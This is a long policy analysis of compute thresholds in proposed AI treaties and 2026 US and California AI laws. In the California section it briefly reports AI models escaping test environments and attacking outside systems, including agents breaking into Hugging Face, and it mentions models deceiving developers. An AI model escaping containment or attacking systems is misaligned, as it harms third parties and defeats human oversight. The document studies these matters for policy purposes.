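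Miotti's earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a ban on models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulation of those above 10^21. By 2025 the ceiling in Miotti's plan was a thousand times higher. The 2023 ban covered possession and use as well as training, so it would have outlawed GPT-4, Claude 2 and Falcon-180B, including copies of Falcon-180B that people had already downloaded. Miotti describes compute as an imperfect proxy for capability and expects both figures to need lowering as methods improve, but does not explain how they were chosen.

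### MIRI's reasons for 10^24

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to hand over its code and data and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing. People could keep using existing models of any size and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP. The coalition would also ban research into better training methods.

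MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains the team's figures. It is the fullest published argument for any of these ceilings and has four premises.

The first argument is that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, or an AI that can do AI research by itself. Scaling laws predict a model's errors, which are hard to translate into abilities, and they assume that methods and data stay the same. This is correct, but it doesn't justify any particular number. The available evidence is about how much compute has been safe so far. xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, which is 500 times the team's proposed ceiling, and the team itself believed that year's frontier models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense.

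The second premise helps to explain this margin. The team expected an agreement to take effect one to two years later, by which time developers would need less compute to reach the same abilities. It cited a threefold fall per year and added that newer data suggested a faster one. The time until a run of 10^24 FLOP matches a 2025 run of 5 × 10^26 is

years = ln(500) ÷ ln(yearly fall in compute needed)

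| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until the margin is gone |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 5.7 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 |
| 16-fold (MIRI's later estimate, low end) | 2.2 |
| 60-fold (MIRI's later estimate, high end) | 1.5 |

The margin is comfortable at the threefold rate, but at the rates MIRI later estimated, it would be nearly or entirely gone if the agreement took two years to negotiate. The initial margin may also be smaller than 500-fold, since Grok 4 was no more capable than some models trained with less compute. So the second premise is well supported, but if the faster estimates are right, 10^24 might be too high for the team's purpose.

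This is why the ceiling depends on the research ban. Scher and colleagues note that the Transformer design alone cut the compute needed about 7.2-fold. Three secret inventions of that size would use up most of the 500-fold margin, and inspectors might have no warning.

The third premise is that current models may be close to dangerous abilities. In late 2025 the team pointed out that AI companies could no longer rule out that their models gave novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. The team also noted that OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The evidence has since become stronger, and Anthropic now says it has met its own threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

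That is a reason to stop sooner, but it also makes a ceiling on training less effective. The agreement leaves existing models in use, and Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI development, governments must control its use as well as the training of new models. A secret project could use the models of 2026 to look for the training methods that the agreement forbids.

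The last premise is that ignorance calls for caution. The team compares the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead and should therefore brake. This supports choosing a low number over a high one, but the same argument would favour 10^23 over 10^24. The comparison also leaves out what is lost by stopping. The driver loses a few minutes, while the world could lose decades of medical and scientific progress. The team acknowledges this loss elsewhere, writing that too low a threshold would "leave a huge amount of value on the table".

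The reasons for the lower figure are more practical. Hobbyists are unlikely to exceed 10^22 FLOP by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless. MIRI calls all the figures a "current best guess" and says it is not committed to them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly describes its figures as "best-guess numbers", left in to make the text feel more concrete.

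Scher and colleagues also cite arms treaties with numerical limits. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made countries scrap existing warships. These treaties show that rival states can accept a numerical limit, even one below what they already have. But a bomb's yield directly measures its destructive power, while 10^24 FLOP will produce a more capable model each year unless the research ban works.

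### Whether 16 chips could break the ban

The agreement requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI says that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a small unmonitored cluster could hardly break the ban. The draft treaty gives the assumptions behind this figure, which are 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. That is the same speed as 16-bit arithmetic at full utilisation:

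- combined speed: 16 × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second
- time: 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 730 days

At 40% utilisation, the run would take 914 days in 8-bit arithmetic and 1,828 days, or five years, in 16-bit. The published figure is therefore conservative, since a real violator would probably need longer.

The lower ceiling for existing models is easier to break. On the team's assumptions, 16 H100s would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, or 91 days at 40% utilisation. Someone could download a powerful open model and exceed the limit on further training within about three months, without owning a cluster that needed monitoring. The team does not address this case in explaining the 16-chip figure.

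Larger undeclared clusters are a more serious problem. Koopmanschap and Barten studied how small a cluster must be before outsiders can no longer find it. The next table shows their findings alongside the time each cluster would need in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

| Undeclared H100s | How visible the site is | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | fits in a 12-metre container, with ordinary cooling units | 5 months | 400 years |
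| 1,000 | cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 15 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | satellites can usually find it | 35 hours | 4 years |
| 100,000 | difficult to conceal | 3.5 hours | 5 months |

Someone could break the 10^24 ban in five months with a container of chips that no satellite could pick out. Breaking a 10^27 ban within a year would take tens of thousands of chips. That may also be possible, because Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner who tried could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. They estimate that around a million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips may have no traceable owner.

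A higher ceiling would therefore be easier to enforce. MIRI accepts that countries probably can't reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, but gave this little weight. Its choice makes sense if models just above 10^24 might be dangerous, since a higher ceiling would allow them. However, a country that obeyed the ban would have to trust that its rivals had no hidden clusters. Scher and colleagues hope that whistleblowers, sales records and surprise inspections will reveal what satellites miss.

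### Aguirre's case for 10^27

Aguirre also wants to prevent superintelligence, but his ceiling of 10^27 FLOP is a thousand times higher. He explains in a footnote that this is "larger than any currently trained AI system", and adds that a larger or smaller number might be justified once people better understand how capability grows with compute.

Alstott had given much the same reason for 10^26 in 2023, but only as a threshold for triggering security rules. The reason is incomplete for a ban, because it shows that the ceiling would allow every existing model but not that models below it would be safe. When Aguirre published the essay in March 2025, 10^27 was a little over twice the estimated compute of Grok-3. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training run would have reached it in about six months.

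The high figure is easier to defend as part of a larger plan. Aguirre calls the limit a "hard backstop" against runaway superintelligence and relies on other rules for models below it. Developers of AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous would be liable for any harm it caused, even if they had not been careless. They would also need a licence, which would require guarantees that the system was safe and controllable. He concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to stop dangerous human-level AI unless the limit is quite low. If his ceiling proved too high, the licensing rules might still prevent a disaster. MIRI's plan has no similar licensing system for larger models.

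Aguirre also counts more computation than most regulators do. He would include the training of the larger model that a distilled model learned from, the generation of training data, and the operations used to produce an answer. A developer would therefore reach 10^27 sooner by his method than under the EU's guidelines, though the two totals would rarely differ by close to a factor of a thousand.

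His second limit, 10^20 operations per second, uses the same number as Biden's order for a different purpose, which is to keep a trained AI system from running too fast for people to control. He does not explain the figure where he introduces it. It may come from the training limit of 10^27 operations, which a cluster running at that speed would reach in 10^7 seconds, or about four months. His two reporting thresholds, 10^25 and 10^18, have the same ratio, and he notes that they correspond to several months of computing.

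For slowing AI down to a pace that people can follow, 10^20 seems far too high. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 8.1 × 10^11 operations to produce one token:

10^20 ÷ (8.1 × 10^11) ≈ 120 million tokens per second

That is more text than 30 million people produce when they all talk at once. Aguirre's limit applies to all the connected models in a system combined, so it would stop a system from growing beyond this size, but it would still allow one that no group of human supervisors could keep up with.

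### The objection that 10^24 forbids useful work

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would rule out new versions of many models already in ordinary use. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above it as of mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, was one of them. The protein model ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, so a slightly larger successor would be illegal without an exemption.

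The monitoring threshold affects even smaller projects. A run of 10^22 FLOP, roughly the amount used to train Meta's 2022 protein model ESM-2, costs about $7,000 at Heim and Koessler's prices. A university group exceeding that amount would need American and Chinese inspectors to visit and approve its code. The agreement would allow exemptions for medical technology, self-driving cars and other work that its director-general considers safe, but either the United States or China could veto them.

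The evidence for these restrictions is indirect. No model trained with between 10^24 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP is known to have caused the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues argue that governments can't wait for such evidence when the harm is irreversible, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction, a figure they attribute to many experts, would be unacceptable.

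However, the 10% estimate covers the danger from all future AI development. The choice between 10^24 and 10^25 depends on the chance that a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would be the one to cause extinction, which must be much smaller. With 2025 methods, a ceiling of 10^25 would have been 50 times below Grok 4 and would have allowed successors to DeepSeek-V3 and ESM3. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, that margin would last about three and a half years, but if it fell tenfold, the margin would last only 20 months. The objection to 10^24 is therefore strong if progress in methods is slow or the research ban works, and weak otherwise.

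### What the thousandfold spread means

The four proposals contain only two clear positions, since the 10^25 figure may not be a proposal. MIRI's ceiling is well below the frontier, while Aguirre's and *A Narrow Path*'s were just above it. The difference follows largely from their aims. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, and a ceiling above every existing model would not halt anything at first. Aguirre wants to allow powerful AI that remains a controllable tool, and a ceiling below existing models would prevent much of that.

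The two sides may also disagree about where the danger begins. Suppose someone thinks it is equally likely to begin in any of the six tenfold steps between 10^24 and 10^30 FLOP. By that estimate, a ceiling of 10^27 has a 50% chance of permitting a dangerous model, and a ceiling of 10^24 has none. For someone who is sure that the danger begins above 10^27, the lower ceiling would rule out a great deal of useful AI without making anyone safer. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the belief that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". If the harm would be that great, even a small chance that the danger begins below 10^27 would justify the lower figure.

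Miotti's proposed ceiling rose 1,000-fold, from 10^24 to 10^27, and different premises do not fully explain the change. The largest known training run grew roughly 20-fold between the two proposals, so a ceiling that kept pace would have risen only to about 2 × 10^25. As Aguirre describes it, the later plan would bring all frontier development into a single international organisation. It may therefore have needed a less drastic ceiling, though this is only an inference. The change shows that people with the same fear of superintelligence can defend very different numbers.

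Whether to set the ceiling above or below the frontier is thus a matter of principle, but the exact number is much more arbitrary. MIRI's arguments would support 3 × 10^23 or 3 × 10^24 about as well as 10^24, and Aguirre's would support any figure somewhat above the training compute of the largest existing model.

With so much uncertainty, the procedure for changing the ceiling matters more than usual. MIRI's draft lets the director-general change it immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. If new methods made 10^24 dangerous, either country could keep the ceiling too high by refusing to lower it. A ceiling that fell automatically every year unless both countries agreed to stop the reductions would better fit the team's argument for caution.

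## 2026: the dispute over 10^25 or 10^26 in US law

California's and New York's laws on advanced AI models set their thresholds at 10^26 training operations. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed federal rules with a threshold of 10^25, the figure the EU had chosen in 2023. David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected that a threshold this low would eventually cover startups. In December a co-founder of Anthropic disclosed that some of the company's most advanced models had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

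### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP only if the developer also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The duties go well beyond those in the state laws. A covered developer would have to test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would be allowed to see the unredacted version and try the developer's most capable models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the proposal, Anthropic also asks for the government to have the power to "block or deter" the release of dangerous models.

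Anthropic's only stated reason for the scope of the rules is that they rest on "our current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models". This is a claim about danger, whereas the White House and the European Commission had chosen their figures by looking at which models already existed. It would be a better reason than theirs if Anthropic had supported it. But the framework doesn't include a calculation or an example of a model that became dangerous at around 10^25 FLOP, so the stated reason would fit a threshold of 3 × 10^24 or 3 × 10^25 equally well.

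Anthropic may have had two further reasons. It knew how much compute it had used to train its own models, so it knew that a 10^26 threshold would miss many of them. It may also have wanted a single definition for Europe and the United States, since it sells its models in both.

Anthropic planned for the number to go out of date. Under its framework, a government agency would review the criteria at least once a year, and the company accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, because the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall. Compute only helps to decide which developers must run tests and hire an evaluator. The case for blocking a model would depend on the results, or on the developer's failure to have the work done properly.

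### The leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's work with the federal government, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language. Mowshowitz reproduces his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026).

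The draft keeps the 10^25 threshold, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Whether it also keeps the revenue and spending conditions is less clear. Cimino's description suggests that it does, since a faithful translation would cover the same companies, but Cimino also said that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. Public discussion of the leak focused on how the government could stop a dangerous model.

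Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

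Cimino said that Anthropic had taken these harm figures directly from California law, where their exact values make little difference to developers. In the draft bill, whether a court may stop a model depends on them. Government lawyers would have to argue in advance that an attack would harm more than 50 people, and the developer's lawyers could reply that it would harm 30. Cimino conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds".

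The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In those areas, a federal line at 10^25 would replace the states' 10^26 line. More models would fall under the rules, but supervision might be weaker than the states are planning. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests outweighed its concern for safety.

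After several days of criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part on state laws. It announced no change to the compute threshold, which was not safety campaigners' main complaint.

### Sacks's objection

Sacks, on the other side of the dispute, objected to 10^25. On 17 October he asked on X whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He said some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but wrote that the bill as drafted would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

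Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The essay calls for legislation that would include audits, evaluators working inside AI companies, and speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, Sacks replied that the proposed cutoff of 10^25 FLOP was about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models, and that smaller firms would bear costs their richer rivals could absorb more easily.

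The figure of 10^27 FLOP for the largest training runs is believable. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and at fivefold growth a year, the largest run would have reached 10^27 by about the end of 2025. A threshold of 10^25 is far too low for a law meant to single out the biggest runs.

Whether it would cover startups depends on the financial criteria. The table applies three rules to five hypothetical developers, assuming all their revenue comes from AI.

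| Largest model (FLOP) | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending | 10^25 with no other condition | Anthropic's framework | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | $50 million | $200 million | covered | exempt | exempt |
| 2 × 10^26 | $200 million | $700 million | covered | exempt | basic duties |
| 3 × 10^25 | none | $2 billion | covered | covered | exempt |
| 8 × 10^25 | $5 billion | $4 billion | covered | covered | exempt |
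| 5 × 10^26 | $5 billion | $4 billion | covered | covered | full duties |

If the bill has no financial conditions, Sacks is right. A training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $14 million in mid-2024. If chip rental prices fall as fast as chip performance per dollar rises, the same run costs about $5 million now and will cost about $1 million by the end of 2030. Many Silicon Valley companies could then afford to train a model above the threshold.

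The objection mostly fails once the revenue and research budget conditions apply. The startup in the first row could train a model with a hundred times as much compute and remain exempt, provided its revenue and research budget stayed small. The framework also exempts the company in the second row, which has some duties under California's law today. Neither condition gets easier to meet as computing gets cheaper, and Anthropic would raise the revenue figure with inflation.

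Two parts of the objection still hold. As the AI industry grows, more companies, including some startups, will pass $500 million in revenue. Paying for an evaluator and two risk reports a year would also burden a company that had just passed that threshold more than it would burden Anthropic, which went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). But a company with $500 million in revenue can afford the evaluator and the reports.

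Both sides have money at stake. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, which invests in startups, so rules that raise startups' costs could reduce the value of such investments. Anthropic would gain if compliance costs held back smaller competitors, and a federal law that overrode the states' rules would spare it from following several sets at once. But on the narrower choice between 10^25 and 10^26, Anthropic argued for the lower figure, even though it would inconvenience the company by covering more of its models.

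### Claude models below 10^26

On 4 December Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who worked on the 2020 paper on scaling laws, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of these models were at the frontier.

This weakens Sacks's comparison. Some companies may well train models with 10^27 FLOP, but if a model can be among the best in the world with less than 10^26, then 10^25 is less than ten times below part of the frontier. The disclosure also fits the research on algorithmic efficiency. xAI trained Grok-3 with roughly 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP and released it in February 2025. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, which is among the slower estimates, a developer could match Grok-3 in December 2026 with

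4.4 × 10^26 ÷ 3^(22/12) ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

The faster estimates put the figure below 10^25. Grok-3 is no longer among the best models, so none of this explains how a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could keep up with the best models of 2026. For that to happen, Anthropic must have gotten more out of each operation than some of its competitors, or its competitors must have used less compute than outsiders assumed.

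Laws that start at 10^26 are seriously but unevenly affected. Under SB 53, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a single model above the threshold. McCandlish said "most" models were below it, which implies that at least one was not, so Anthropic is almost certainly still covered as a company and must publish a safety framework and follow it. But it must publish a risk summary with a new model only if that model is itself above 10^26. If Anthropic releases a state-of-the-art Claude model below the threshold, whatever it publishes about that model's risks is voluntary.

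California could have avoided this. When Senator Scott Wiener narrowed SB 53 in September 2025 to satisfy its opponents, one of his changes excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. Until then, a large developer's duties could also cover its smaller models. That exclusion attracted much less attention than the increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, but it mattered more for Anthropic, whose revenue is far above both figures.

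A developer that never exceeds 10^26 would not be covered by the law, no matter how capable its models or how high its revenue. In 2023 Divyansh Kaushik worried that companies might use less compute to avoid reporting. McCandlish's disclosure is not evidence that Anthropic did this, because any company would prefer to get the same model for less money.

The disclosure is good evidence that 10^26 is too high to mark the frontier, but it doesn't show that 10^25, the threshold Anthropic proposed, is the right replacement. McCandlish gave no total for any particular model, and "less than 10^26" could mean 9 × 10^25 or 9 × 10^24. A threshold of 5 × 10^25 would have caught the frontier models in the first case, but even 10^25 would miss them in the second.

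McCandlish also did not say how Anthropic counts compute. The definition that the California Department of Technology quotes on its website includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. Suppose pre-training took 7 × 10^25 FLOP and the later stages took another 3.5 × 10^25. The total would be 1.05 × 10^26, so the model would be below the 10^26 threshold if only pre-training counted but above it under the legal definition. Some of the models may also have learned from a larger model, and SB 53's definition does not mention the compute used to train the larger one.

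"Most" is less informative than it sounds, because developers release small models alongside their best ones, and nobody would expect the small ones to exceed 10^26. The important claim is that some of the models below 10^26 were at the frontier. This is Anthropic's description of its own products, and it helps Anthropic's case for 10^25. Still, a company has little reason to invent such a claim, since competitors would learn from it that they could spend less.

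### What California is reviewing

California has two separate processes under way, and only one of them concerns the definition of a frontier model.

The better-known one produced *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by California's Government Operations Agency, on 18 November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the report's main recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Companies would also have to report more kinds of safety incidents. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to carry out the recommendations.

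None of the recommendations listed in the announcement changes the 10^26 figure, but the first could make it less important. If baseline standards apply to every AI company, a compute threshold only determines which companies have additional duties. Read literally, the first recommendation would cover far more startups than Anthropic's proposal, since even a company with ten employees and a small model would need independent testing. The legislature will probably have to add some lower limit, which would again require choosing a number.

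One reason the announcement gives for acting is the "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems. In the best known of these, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not consider the attack serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047.

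The law's definition of an incident more likely explains this than the 10^26 line does, because the state's answer was about the reporting threshold. SB 53 mostly requires a report when someone has died or been injured, or when a catastrophic risk has led to harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in that injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage does not easily fit any of these categories.

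Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would not have changed that. Anthropic's framework uses nearly the same list of incidents, so a similar attack might also go unreported under its proposal. SB 1047 started at 10^26 too, but it would have required a report when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, which fits the Hugging Face attack much better. The recommendation to expand incident reporting therefore addresses the gap.

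The second process is a yearly review that SB 53 requires. By 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It accepted public comments until June 2026, six months before McCandlish's disclosure. No recommendation is known to have been published by early December.

The legislature told the department to consider much the same practical points as Newsom's experts listed, such as whether outsiders can check who is covered. These points favour compute over tests of capability, but they don't help choose between 10^25 and 10^26, because the two are equally simple and equally hard to verify.

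The more useful instruction is that the definition should apply to "foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If McCandlish is right, the present definition does not reliably do so. The California Legislature partly anticipated this in 2025, when it wrote in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. It did not foresee that frontier models from one of the largest companies would fall below the threshold within about a year.

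The department can only recommend a change, and the legislature would have to pass it. An earlier draft of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust part of the definition by regulation, but Wiener removed that power in the same amendments that excluded the smaller models. If Congress adopted Anthropic's 10^25 without overriding the state laws, California would have a strong reason to adopt it too, because the department has to follow suitable federal definitions.

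*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published on 10 November with Scott Singer as lead writer, is meant to guide decisions like this one. It lists which companies the rules should cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Singer and colleagues write that governments may lock in bad policies if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. In their account, SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence about risks and letting officials check it.

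For a law with that purpose, missing a frontier model is a serious mistake, because officials have the least evidence about the newest models. Including a harmless model creates some paperwork for its developer. This favours a lower threshold as long as the duties remain light, but the argument gets weaker if California adds mandatory testing and shutdown orders.

Some contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the dispute. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, is at OpenAI. A third contributor, Michael Chen, joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which the state consulted for its November report. All three finished their work on the Carnegie report before they moved.

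### 2023 and 2026

Biden's officials reportedly chose 10^26 to exempt the models of 2023, and the executive order called for regular updates. People on both sides still tend to argue as if the number had always been either right or wrong. An Anthropic model that reaches the frontier with less compute in 2026 doesn't show that the officials' original choice was wrong.

The decision to keep 10^26 in state laws is more recent and has to be justified separately. When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, legislators could already see from GPT-5 that the most capable model was not always the one trained with the most compute, although they couldn't have known what Anthropic would disclose 15 months later.

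Whether 10^26 is reasonable now depends on what a law is for. If the aim is to find the largest training runs, Sacks's figure of 10^27 suggests that the threshold could go up. If the aim is to cover the most capable models, 10^26 is too high on McCandlish's evidence. Any single figure might work poorly for that purpose, because frontier models now seem to range from below 10^26 to around 10^27. A law aimed at dangerous models needs tests, and compute can only help decide who should run them.

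Anthropic's combination of a low compute threshold with revenue and spending conditions is a sensible way to meet the second and third aims, because company size mostly determines which developers are covered. The exact compute figure therefore matters less. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research has very probably trained a model above 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so tripling the threshold would exempt few such developers. It could still exempt particular models if the duties apply model by model, and only the developers know how many.

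California could also keep the 10^26 threshold and restore the provision Wiener removed in 2025. A company that had trained one model above the threshold would then have duties for all its highly capable models, including the Claude models that now fall below it. The provision would not cover developers whose models had all stayed under 10^26, and such developers will become more common if methods keep improving at the estimated rates.
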